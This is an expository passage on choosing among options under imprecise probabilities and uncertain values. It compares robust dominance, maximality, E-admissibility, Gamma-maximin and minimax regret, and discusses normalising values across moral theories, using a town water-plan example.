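Jansen and colleagues apply the full method to their invented data on six algorithms. Running time and performance are cardinal, and explainability is ordinal. They assume that each of the five scenarios is at least as likely as the next. The credal set has five corner points. Scenario 1 is certain at the first, scenarios 1 and 2 each have probability one half at the second, and so on up to the fifth, where all five scenarios have probability one fifth.

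Six algorithms form 30 ordered pairs, and each pair needs one program for each of the five corner points. The analyst therefore solves 150 programs for each value of delta. Jansen and colleagues report these results:

| Comparison | Undominated algorithms | Algorithms that dominate all |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | None |
| Robust dominance, delta 0 | 1, 2, 4 | None |
| Robust dominance, half the largest feasible delta | 1, 4 | None |
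| Robust dominance, largest feasible delta | 1 | 1 |

The published scores show why most of these algorithms are kept or eliminated at delta 0. The sixth algorithm, for example, was on the Pareto front only because of its running time in scenario 5. But the first algorithm does better on all three objectives in scenario 1 than the sixth does in scenario 5, and better on all three in scenario 5 than the sixth does in scenario 1. Since scenario 1 is at least as likely as scenario 5, this outweighs the sixth algorithm's advantage. The first algorithm is also better on every objective in scenarios 2, 3 and 4. This argument uses only the rankings of the consequences and of the scenarios.

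We need cardinal information to exclude the third algorithm. Its running-time score never falls below 0.58, while the first algorithm's drops to 0.56 in scenario 5. If the scores only ranked consequences, someone could care about little except reaching 0.57 and therefore prefer the third algorithm. Cardinal scores rule out that value model because it assigns a large value to a tiny improvement around 0.57 and almost none to much larger improvements elsewhere.

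The second and fourth algorithms stay because of running time. If all five scenarios are equally likely, their average running-time scores are 0.738 and 0.770, against 0.726 for the first algorithm, so they rank above it under a value model that puts nearly all the weight on running time.

By the same reasoning, however, the fifth algorithm should also remain undominated when delta is 0. It scores 0.79 on performance in scenario 1, and the next best, the first algorithm, scores 0.71. The credal set includes the distribution that makes scenario 1 certain, and when delta is 0 the set of value models includes weighted sums that put nearly all the weight on performance. Under that pair, the fifth algorithm has the highest expected value of the six, so no other algorithm can dominate it. The published scores and definitions therefore imply that at least four algorithms are undominated, but Jansen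 and colleagues list three. A positive delta may exclude such one-sided value models, so the results in the last two rows may still be correct.

Whichever count is right, the example supports the conclusion that partial knowledge of probabilities and values can remove options that Pareto comparison keeps. However, narrowing the options to a single algorithm required the largest feasible delta, and none of the chooser's judgements support a delta that large.

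### Why undominated options are on the Pareto front

Robust dominance would be hard to defend if it kept an option that was worse than another in every respect. Jansen and colleagues prove that every undominated option is on the Pareto front if there are at most countably many states and every distribution in the credal set gives each state positive probability.

Suppose Y beats X in the Pareto sense. Then every value model gives Y at least as high a value as X in each state, and a higher value in at least one. If that state has positive probability, Y also has the higher expected value, so Y strictly dominates X.

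The six-algorithm example doesn't meet the condition, because scenarios 2 to 5 have probability zero when scenario 1 is certain. The result still holds trivially there, since all six algorithms are on the Pareto front. A weaker condition is enough. Strict dominance requires Y to be better under at least one admissible pair, so each state needs positive probability under at least one distribution in the credal set. The example meets this weaker condition because one of its distributions makes all five scenarios equally likely. If every distribution gave some state probability zero, X could be worse than Y only in that state, and the two options would tie.

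In their work on classifiers, Jansen and colleagues prove the inclusion without such a condition, but they use a larger Pareto front. They remove a classifier only if another beats it on every data set, whereas the usual definition requires a strict advantage on only one.

### How quickly the computation grows

The 150 programs for the six algorithms are small, with at most 32 unknown values each, one for each of the 30 consequences and two for the all-zero and all-one score lists. Most of the computation comes from the constraints. If the scores ranked every pair of consequences, there would be 496 improvements and 122,760 comparisons between improvements. Many pairs are unranked, so there are fewer comparisons than this, but the maximum grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of consequences. With 20 options and 50 scenarios, it would be about 126 billion.

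The number of corner points can also be a problem. Ranking the states by probability gives only as many corner points as there are states. But Jansen and colleagues warn that a credal set based on lower limits for the probabilities of events can have up to m! for m states, which is over 3.6 million for ten states. They list several kinds of credal set whose corner points can be found efficiently, including sets that give a range for the probability of each state.

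Some constraints are redundant. When delta is zero, a program that already makes a better than b and b better than c doesn't need a separate constraint to make a better than c. Jansen and colleagues suggest keeping only the comparisons from which the others follow, but finding those also takes computation. In 2022 they still left it to future work to remove redundant constraints and to find simpler programs that approximate the answer.

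An analyst who assumes a weighted sum can avoid most of this work, because only the weights are then unknown. As in the town's case, the analyst can calculate the lead at each pairing of a corner point of the credal set with a corner point of the allowed weights. However, some residents would not accept the assumption of a weighted sum.

### Can other options affect the ranking?

Some methods can reverse the ranking of two options when an irrelevant third option is added. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with average ranks. One classifier scores 0.8 on three data sets and 0.6 on two, while a second scores 0.6 on the first three and 0.8 on the other two. The first has the better average rank. Adding a third classifier that scores 0.9 on the first three data sets and 0.7 on the other two gives the second a better average rank than the first, although the scores of both are unchanged. They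 point out that robust dominance avoids this problem because it compares two options using only the results of those two.

This guarantee holds only if the set of value models stays the same. It can fail if the analyst builds the preference system from the consequences of the available options, as Jansen and colleagues do in their multi-objective work. Suppose the town knew that p was exactly 0.4 and the council had set no limits on w. Under the value model with diminishing returns from the earlier table, plan 1 is worth 0.49 and plan 3 is worth 0.50, but the plain average puts plan 1 ahead at 0.52, so the two plans are unranked.

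When the sixth plan is added, as before, every fitting value model must value the rise in supply from 0.5 to 0.9 at exactly twice the rise from 0.3 to 0.5. If the smaller rise is worth a, plan 1 leads plan 3 by 0.4 × 2a − 0.6 × a = 0.2a. Plan 1 therefore now strictly dominates plan 3, even though the two plans, the forecast and the council's values are unchanged. An analyst can prevent an added plan from changing the comparison by fixing the set of consequences before looking at the options, or by stating the limits on the value models directly.

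Even with a fixed set of value models, robust dominance can fail to rank any option above another. The woman comparing job offers has three to choose from, and Jansen and colleagues suppose that she can rank four economic scenarios by probability. The first job has the best of the twelve possible consequences in the most likely scenario (5,000 a month with all five benefits) and the worst in the least likely scenario (1,000 a month with no benefits). None of the three jobs robustly dominates another, so she still has to choose among all three.

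## Which options may be chosen when several remain?

The town is in much the same position as the woman with three job offers. It can drop plan 5, which plan 1 strictly dominates, but plans 1 to 4 remain and it can build only one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Some only eliminate options and may leave more than one. Others assign each option a single number and select the option with the best number.

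Most of these rules need only the expected weighted scores at the ends of the ranges for p and w, because each plan's lowest and highest scores occur there.

| Plan | p = 0.3, w = 0.3 | p = 0.3, w = 0.7 | p = 0.7, w = 0.3 | p = 0.7, w = 0.7 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.494 | 0.486 | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.486 | 0.654 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.494 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.654 |
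| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.410 | 0.690 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.471 | 0.419 | 0.543 | 0.587 | 0.419 | 0.587 |

### Rules that reject options

*Interval dominance* rejects an option if its highest value is below another option's lowest value. Plan 3 has the best lowest value, 0.5. Every plan can reach at least 0.5, so the rule keeps all five, including plan 5. It rejects so little because it compares values that can't occur together. Plan 5 reaches 0.587 only if p is 0.7, while plan 1 falls to 0.486 only if p is 0.3. The same forecast applies to both plans, and whichever forecast is right, plan 1 has the higher value.

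*Maximality*, Walley's rule, compares options under the same admissible pair and keeps the undominated ones, here plans 1 to 4. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) uses a slightly more lenient version, which first removes options that are not on the Pareto front and then rejects an option only if a rival is better under every distribution. The two versions differ only when options tie, and plans 1 and 5 never tie.

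*E-admissibility* keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one admissible pair. ("E" stands for expectation.) Plan 1 is best when p and w are both 0.7, plan 2 is best when p is 0.3 and w is 0.7, and plan 4 is best when w is 0.3. Plan 5 is always behind plan 1. Plan 3 is never best either, because the average of plan 1's value and plan 2's value is

0.5 + 0.1w,

whatever p is. At least one of the two plans must be worth this average or more. Since w is at least 0.3, one of them is always worth at least 0.53, against 0.5 for plan 3. E-admissibility therefore leaves plans 1, 2 and 4.

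The table alone couldn't have shown this, because an option can be best in the middle of the ranges without being best at any corner. For example, a plan worth 0.6 under every pair would lose to another plan at each of the four corners, but would be best when p and w are both 0.5, where plans 1, 2 and 4 are each worth 0.55.

### Rules that pick a winner

*Gamma-maximin* picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. (Many theorists write the credal set as the Greek letter gamma.) Here it picks plan 3, whose lowest expected value is 0.5, compared with 0.486 for plans 1 and 2. Troffaes compares the rule to a game against an opponent who sees the town's choice and then picks the distribution that is worst for the town.

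The *best-case rule*, or Gamma-maximax, picks the option with the highest maximum expected value. Here that is plan 4, which is worth 0.69 if the council gives supply the least weight its range allows.

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a given pair is how much less it is worth than the best available option under that pair. Each regret is the largest of several differences in worth between options, so here too it is enough to check the corners.

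| Plan | p = 0.3, w = 0.3 | p = 0.3, w = 0.7 | p = 0.7, w = 0.3 | p = 0.7, w = 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.124 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.168 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.244 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.219 | 0.235 | 0.147 | 0.067 | 0.235 |

Plan 3 wins again, but only narrowly, and its win depends on which other plans are available. If the town could choose only between plans 3 and 4, plan 3's largest regret would still be 0.19, but plan 4's would be only 0.09, so the rule would pick plan 4. Adding plan 1 reverses that choice, even though plan 1 is not chosen itself. Plan 4's largest regret rises to 0.244, because plan 1 is far better than plan 4 when p and w are both 0.7. Plan 1's own largest regret is 0.196, so the rule picks plan 3.

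Only options that are best under some pair can have this effect. Plan 5 is not best under any pair, so withdrawing it would leave every other plan's regret unchanged. Whether the effect is a fault depends on why the chooser cares about regret. Councillors who expect to have to justify passing up a better plan have a reason to consider the whole list. If they care only about water and the river, it is hard to see why a plan they won't build should matter. Anyone who wants plan 3 could also get it chosen by proposing plan 1. Gamma-maximin avoids the problem because an option's lowest value doesn't depend on what else is available.

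### How the rules are related

Troffaes proves that the rules are nested, and the reasons are short:

- A best-case option is E-admissible. Under the pair where it reaches its highest value, no rival can do better, because no rival gets that high under any pair.
- An E-admissible option survives maximality. No rival beats it under the pair where it is best, so no rival beats it under every pair.
- An option that survives maximality also survives interval dominance. If a rival's lowest value were above the option's highest, the rival would be better under every pair.
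- A Gamma-maximin option survives maximality. A rival that was better under every pair would also have a higher lowest value.

Troffaes proves these results only for doubt about probabilities, but the same arguments work for pairs. He doesn't cover minimax regret. Like Gamma-maximin, it never chooses an option when a rival is better under every pair, because the rival would also have less regret under every pair. Neither rule guarantees E-admissibility, as plan 3 shows.

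The rules also respond differently to better evidence. If new measurements let the hydrologists raise the lower end of their range for p from 0.3 to 0.4, plan 1 is always worth at least 0.512, which is more than plan 3 is worth.

| Rule | Plans allowed, p from 0.3 to 0.7 | Plans allowed, p from 0.4 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
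| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Gamma-maximin | 3 | 1 |
| Best-case rule | 4 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | 3 | 1 |

Troffaes points out that under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, shrinking the credal set can remove options from the allowed list but never add them. An option that is best under some pair in the smaller set was already best under that pair in the larger one. Under gamma-maximin, a smaller set can add an option. Plan 1 lost because of the forecasts near 0.3, and it becomes the choice once the measurements exclude them. The choice under the best-case rule can change in the same way. If the council raised its lower limit on w to 0.4, plan 4's best case would drop to 0.62, and plans 1 and 2 would tie for first.

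Switching is not irrational in itself, since someone who maximises expected utility also changes their choice when the evidence changes. But switching matters if the town wants to stop spending money on designs it won't use. Under the three rules that only reject options, the town can safely discard a rejected plan today, because narrower ranges will never reverse the rejection. Under Gamma-maximin or minimax regret, the town would have discarded plan 1 too early.

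Computing time can also affect the choice of rule. With n options and a known value model, Troffaes counts 2n linear programs for interval dominance, n² − n for maximality and n for E-admissibility. For 100 options, the counts are 200, 9,900 and 100. He suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter, since it never removes an option that the other two would keep. The low count for E-admissibility doesn't apply when the value model is also uncertain, because the analyst must then search for a distribution and a value model at the same time, which a linear program cannot do.

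### Is plan 3 a reasonable choice?

Gamma-maximin and minimax regret both pick plan 3, maximality allows it and E-admissibility forbids it. The same disagreement arises with a single objective and no doubt about values. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example with two states and three options. Option f is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, option g is worth the reverse, and option h is worth 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state is between 0.25 and 0.75.

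The expected values of f and g can each be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Gamma-maximin therefore picks h, whose value is always 0.4. Maximality keeps all three, because each option has a higher expected value than any given alternative under some distribution. E-admissibility keeps only f and g, because their expected values add up to 1, so at least one of them is always worth 0.5 or more, which is higher than h's 0.4. In the town's problem, plans 1 and 2 correspond to f and g, and plan 3 corresponds to h.

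Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues that nobody should choose an option like h. A person in doubt about the probabilities regards every distribution they haven't ruled out as fit to use, and h is not the best choice under any of them. Levi compares judging such an option acceptable to judging a statement true after ruling out the possibility that it is true.

He also argues that maximality ignores relevant information. Suppose that you know nothing about the probabilities of two states. You can bet on either state, winning $55 if you are right and losing $45 if you are wrong, or you can refuse to bet. Whatever the probabilities are, at least one of the bets has an expected gain of $5 or more, so refusing is never best. If you would instead win $45 or lose $55, refusing is best when the states are equally likely, because each bet then has an expected loss of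 $5. E-admissibility rules out refusing in the first case and allows it in the second. Maximality allows all three options in both cases, because it compares only two options at a time and neither option in any pair has the higher expected value under every probability.

To picture the dispute, it helps to treat each distribution in the credal set as the opinion of one expert on a committee, as Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) do in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*. An option is E-admissible if at least one expert considers it the best. Under maximality, it is enough that for each rival some expert prefers the option to that rival, and the expert can be different each time. No expert considers plan 3 the best, but the experts disagree about which plan is, so plan 3 looks like a natural compromise.

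Every expert would prefer a coin toss between plans 1 and 2 to the compromise, plan 3. If the town builds plan 1 on heads and plan 2 on tails, the expected score is 0.5 + 0.1w, which is at least 0.03 more than plan 3's under every admissible pair. Troffaes uses a similar argument to question whether maximality should keep such options, and notes that it never applies to E-admissible options. Schervish and colleagues prove a converse for a known value model and a closed credal set. If an option is not best under any distribution in the set, some lottery over the options that are best under at least one has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. So in that setting, the options that maximality keeps and E-admissibility rejects are exactly those that lose to a lottery but not to any single option. The converse can fail when the value model is also in doubt, because averaging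 the evaluations from two admissible pairs does not generally give the evaluation from a third admissible pair.

Walley accepted that the two rules agree when lotteries over the options are available, and thought it reasonable to assume that such lotteries are available. Levi replied that they usually aren't. If every lottery over the options were always an option, nobody could ever face a choice between just two things. A town, for example, may be unable to defend choosing its water supply by tossing a coin. If it can't use the coin, it doesn't gain a better plan to build just because the coin toss would have been better than plan 3.

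The coin also creates a difficulty for Gamma-maximin. Before the toss, the coin guarantees an expected score of at least 0.53, so Gamma-maximin ranks it above plan 3. After the toss, the town has plan 1 or plan 2, whose lowest value is 0.486, and under the same rule the town would switch to plan 3. Reversals like this are one reason Gamma-maximin is controversial for sequential choices.

The remaining argument for plan 3 is the security it offers. Someone who chooses option f cannot tell whether its expected value is as low as 0.25, and option h avoids that danger. E-admissibility gives this security no weight. It would rule out h at 0.49 just as it would at 0.1, but permit it at 0.5, even though h's worst-case advantage over the other two options hardly changes between 0.49 and 0.5.

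*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives two further reasons to prefer maximality to E-admissibility, which it calls the "liberal rule". One is that E-admissibility can allow an option in a choice between two and forbid it when a third is added, even though the third isn't clearly better than it. For example, it allows plan 3 against plan 1 alone and against plan 2 alone, but forbids it when both are available. Levi accepts this. On his view, choosing an option doesn't commit anyone to ranking it above the rest, so there is no ranking for an added option to upset. Maximality can also forbid an option when another is added, as it allows plan 5 against plan 3 alone but forbids it once plan 1 is available. This dependence is milder, because plan 1 is better than plan 5 whatever the facts and weights are.

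Mogensen's other reason comes from a problem by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black makes both preferred bets better than their alternatives, and Mogensen concludes that E-admissibility forbids this pattern while maximality permits it. The argument is weaker than it looks, because each choice is between two bets and the rules agree when there are only two options, as Mogensen himself says. Both rules allow either bet each time. Even if someone chose both bets at once, the popular combination would tie for best when the probability of black is one third, so it would be E-admissible.

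Schervish and colleagues show that Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all pass one common test of rationality, so the test can't be used to choose between them. Under each rule, no finite set of bets that a person would insist on taking one by one can add up to a certain loss.

The size of the sacrifice seems a better guide. Plan 3 protects the town from a shortfall of at most 0.014 compared with plan 1 or plan 2, but it gives up as much as 0.154 when p or 1 − p is 0.7 and w is 0.7. That is a poor trade, and few people who care about security would need to make it. Levi's $55 bets are different, although E-admissibility treats the two cases alike. Since the person knows nothing about the probabilities, the expected loss from either bet could be close to $45, so refusing looks much more sensible.

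Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between maximality and E-admissibility. They allow an option if, for each rival, there is a distribution under which the option does at least as well, and these distributions all lie within a chosen distance ε of one another. At ε = 0 this is E-admissibility, and for a large enough ε it is maximality. Plan 3 matches plan 1 only if p is at most one third, and plan 2 only if p is at least two thirds. These forecasts differ by at least a third, and the hydrologists' whole range is only 0.4 wide, so by this measure plan 3 is far from being best under any single forecast. The rule leaves ε open, so the chooser has to decide how much disagreement among the experts is acceptable.

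### Does maximality permit too much?

In the town's case, maximality rejects only one plan out of five. The more serious worry is that it may reject almost nothing when uncertainty is severe. Mogensen's paper contains the best-known example. He compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. If only these direct effects counted, donating to the Against Malaria Foundation would be far better.

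Mogensen asks what follows for someone who wants to do the most good overall and counts effects in the far future as much as effects today. His argument has three steps:

1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects. Even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction would outweigh the direct benefits. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.
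2. The evidence about these effects is too weak to fix their direction. Saving children might increase the population or, because parents then have fewer children, reduce it. Studies disagree about this, and a larger population could put more strain on the environment or speed up innovation. A reasonable credal set therefore contains some distributions that favour the nets and some that favour the wishes.
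3. Neither donation is better under every distribution, so maximality permits both.

Mogensen admits he can't prove the second step and relies on a widely shared intuition that the evidence is this ambiguous. He claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality, not that it is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual ranking of charities is right, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports it without understating the uncertainty.

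Anyone more confident than Mogensen that the nets are better can treat the argument's conclusion as a reason to reject maximality. This would not help them much without a better rule, and E-admissibility gives the same answer when there are only two options. It could give a different answer if there were more. Suppose the wishes are better than the nets only under distributions where saving lives leads to harmful population growth. Under those distributions, funding family planning might be better still. If there were such an alternative for every distribution that favours the wishes over the nets, donating to Make-A-Wish would never be best, and E-admissibility would forbid it, as it forbids plan 3. Mogensen takes this possibility seriously but doubts that suitable alternatives exist, since many sensible-looking projects have failed or done harm.

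Gamma-maximin would usually select a single option, but Mogensen objects that it makes people act as if the worst estimate for each option were true. He thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

The permissiveness also comes from the credal set. When the hydrologists narrowed their range, maximality rejected another plan without any change to the rule. If the evidence about the far future leaves the direction of the effects open, a rule that ranked the donations would have to base its ranking on something other than the evidence. The objection is therefore strongest against someone who accepts a very wide credal set and feels sure that the nets are better, because those two judgements conflict.

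### Choosing in two steps

Supporters of a permissive rule can also reply that the rule removes options on the basis of expected value, and a second criterion can then decide among the rest. Levi's theory works this way. Schervish and colleagues describe it as lexicographic, meaning that later criteria apply only to the options that earlier ones have left. E-admissibility comes first, followed by other considerations such as what Levi calls security, a measure of how bad things could get.

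For the town, the first step leaves plans 1, 2 and 4. If the council measures security by the lowest expected value, plans 1 and 2 tie at 0.486 and eliminate plan 4, which has 0.41. If it instead uses the lowest weighted score in any single state, plan 4 is best because it never falls below 0.41, while plans 1 and 2 can fall to 0.36 when w is 0.7 and the rain doesn't suit them. So the council can use the second step to choose among these plans only after it has decided which bad cases it wants to guard against.

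The order of the steps also matters. Plan 3 has the highest minimum expected value, but E-admissibility rules it out before the second step. If the first step used maximality instead, plan 3 would pass it and win. Apart from ties, using Gamma-maximin after maximality always gives the same result as using Gamma-maximin alone, because the options it chooses would survive maximality anyway. In Levi's version, the first step does affect the result, because it limits what people may give up for security.

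A second step helps less with the two charities. The lowest expected value of each donation depends on the same guesses about the far future that left the donations unranked. Counting only the direct effects would favour the nets, but someone who wants to do the most good overall would have to explain why the choice should depend on effects they consider a tiny part of the total.

Jansen and colleagues suggest another way to separate E-admissible options, which is to measure how large a set of distributions makes each one best. In their version of the f, g and h example, the probability of the first state is between 0.3 and 0.8. Option f is best from 0.5 upwards, a range of 0.3, and g is best below 0.5, a range of 0.2. They say one could argue for f on this basis.

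For the town, the same idea gives an answer that depends on how the council states its doubt about w. Plan 4 is best in about 41% of the area covered by the ranges for p and w, and plans 1 and 2 are each best in about 29%. But the council could equally have given a range for the exchange rate between the two objectives, w/(1 − w), which runs from 3/7 to 7/3. The admissible pairs would be the same, but plan 4's share would fall to about 23% and the shares of plans 1 and 2 would rise to about 38% each. Measuring areas is close to averaging over the pairs as if they were all equally plausible, and the council has said nothing to support that.

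## Why not average over the value models?

Measuring how much of the range favours each plan already comes close to putting probabilities on the council's weights. A Bayesian, who represents every kind of doubt by probabilities, would assign them explicitly. The town would give a probability to each value model, as it does to each state, and build the plan with the highest expected score over both. Each plan then has a single score, so the town can rank them all and needs no special rule for plans it can't compare.

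*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this approach for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory rates options by their *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing them, and the person has a *credence*, or degree of belief, in each theory. The person multiplies each theory's rating of an option by their credence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. The book calls this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

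One of their examples shows an advantage of averaging over E-admissibility. Susan has three options and thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters and that it doesn't. Option A is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. B seems the sensible choice, because A and C each carry an even chance of a grave wrong. But B isn't best under either view, so if those two views are the only value models in the set, E-admissibility forbids it, as it forbids plan 3. Averaging allows B and still rejects plan 3, since plan 1 or plan 2 has a higher expected score whatever probabilities the town uses. Averaging can distinguish a compromise that gives up a little from one that gives up a lot, because it takes account of the size of the loss.

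### Averaging the town's plans

Suppose the town treats p and w as independent and every value between 0.3 and 0.7 as equally likely for each. A plan's score is linear in p and linear in w, so its overall expected score is its score when p and w both equal their mean, 0.5. The middle column of the table gives these scores, and the other two columns give the scores for slightly different mean weights on supply.

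| Plan | Mean w = 0.45 | Mean w = 0.5 | Mean w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.55 | 0.555 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.55 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.585 | 0.55 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.5055 | 0.505 | 0.5045 |

Plans 1, 2 and 4 tie at 0.55. Plan 4 wins if the mean is 0.45, and plans 1 and 2 win jointly if it is 0.55. The choice therefore depends on the mean, which nobody on the council has specified.

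Treating all weights as equally likely is not a neutral way to fill the gap, because the result changes if the council treats all values of the exchange rate w/(1 − w) as equally likely instead. The mean weight on supply is then about 0.555, and plans 1 and 2 win. With the inverse rate, (1 − w)/w, the mean weight is about 0.445, and plan 4 wins.

Averaging also makes the council act as though it had agreed on a single weight, the mean of w. That is reasonable if its members find some weights more plausible than others, but otherwise it hides their disagreement without settling it.

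### Comparing units between value models

Averaging would have another difficulty even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Suppose the town has only two value models, "only supply counts" and "only river health counts", and gives each a credence of one half. With p at 0.5, plan 1 has an expected supply score of 0.6 and a river score of 0.5, while plan 4 has 0.2 and 0.9, so both average 0.55. Now double every value in the second model. Anyone who used that model alone would make the same choices as before, but plan 1's average rises to 0.8 and plan 4's to 1.0, so plan 4 wins.

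The choice of unit is arbitrary because preferences don't determine it. The same problem arises between people. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Robust dominance, maximality and E-admissibility avoid the problem because they compare options only within one value model at a time, though worst-case rules such as Gamma-maximin do not. Jansen and colleagues' convention of giving the worst consequence 0 and the best 1 is therefore harmless for robust dominance, but averaging with it assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally in every model.

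Large units can also make small credences decisive. If the town has only 1% credence in the river model, plan 4 still beats plan 1 when that model's unit is more than 99 times the other's. In a more extreme case from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism, and the remaining credence goes to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views agree on the value of a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected choiceworthiness for such results and looks for alternatives in theories of how to aggregate the welfare of different people. MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes cause the same problem when the uncertainty is purely factual, so it is a problem for decision theory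 as a whole. This reply is fair if the stakes really are enormous and don't just result from the choice of unit.

### Can the models' own numbers fix the unit?

Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range of values, so that the best available option has the same value under each theory, and so does the worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object with the case of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If the ranges are equal, a lie is as bad under the ban as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

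They prefer to equalise the *variance*, a measure of how widely a theory's values are spread around their mean. Their aim is to give theories with equal credence "equal say" over the choice, and one of their arguments is geometrical:

1. With n options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space.
2. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on the choice. All such theories lie on one straight line.
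3. A theory's influence is its distance from that line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its values (the square root of the variance).
4. Theories have equal influence when their standard deviations, and therefore their variances, are equal.

The result depends on using Euclidean distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that another standard measure of distance leads back to equal ranges, and they admit that the Euclidean measure isn't obviously right. Their second argument for equal variance is based on voting. Under certain assumptions, equal variance is the only method that gives every theory the same expected gain from a small increase in its credence, measured in the units that the method itself assigns.

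For the town, equalising the variance over the five plans puts plans 1 and 2 slightly ahead of plan 4. But suppose someone proposes a plan that supplies no water and leaves river health at 0.5. Nobody would build it, since plan 3 is just as good for the river and supplies more water. Yet adding it widens the spread of supply scores, which shrinks the supply model's unit and makes plan 4 the winner. Equalising the ranges is no better, because the same proposal turns a tie between plans 1, 2 and 4 into a win for plan 4.

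Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method that sets the units separately for each decision can also lead to cycles. When there are only two options, such a method can use only which one each theory prefers, so it chooses the option preferred by the theories with more total credence. Suppose one theory with credence 0.4 ranks C above B above A, a second with credence 0.3 ranks A above C above B, and a third with credence 0.3 ranks B above A above C. The method then chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

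Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose setting the units once, across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by the person's initial probability of facing them. The useless water plan could then no longer change the result, but the council would need to know how supply and river health vary across every plan it might consider. They accept that their method is hard to use and present it as a standard of correct choice, not a procedure. The standard is also open to dispute. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can prescribe a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

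MacAskill and colleagues reject both rules as accounts of how theories really compare. Take two forms of utilitarianism that agree about people, one of which also counts animals. It is natural to think that a human life has the same value in both, and that a world with many animals has more at stake under the second. Their example has three options:

| Option | Only humans count | Animals count too | Animals count too, same range as first theory |
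|---|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Equalising the ranges cuts the value of the 100 human lives from 100 to 20 just because someone has started to care about animals. Equalising the variances also reduces it. MacAskill and Ord, who worked on both the book and the article, reserve variance normalisation for theories that don't already share a scale.

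### Looking for a shared unit

The animal example suggests using whatever the models agree on. Sometimes a third model makes two others comparable. Abel, another of MacAskill and colleagues' characters, is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but he knows exactly how he would weigh them if both did. He can use that exchange rate to compare the theory that only pleasure counts with the theory that only achievement counts. Similarly, a councillor who is sure how to trade supply against river health if both matter could use that rate to put the two single-objective models on a common scale.

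However, the links can contradict each other. MacAskill and colleagues describe three theories. In the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; in the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and in the third, a unit of beauty is worth two of pleasure. A person can rationally take all three seriously, but no choice of units gives each good the same value in every theory where it appears. The philosopher Christian Tarsney would require the person to have some belief that explains the difference. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this requirement assumes the comparison that a sceptic denies anyone needs to make.

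They favour a *universal scale*, which they explain by comparison with mass. On one view in metaphysics, an object has its mass independently of other objects, and one object is heavier than another because of the mass each has. If options have degrees of choiceworthiness in the same way, one theory can give every option twice the choiceworthiness that another does, even though both lead to the same choices.

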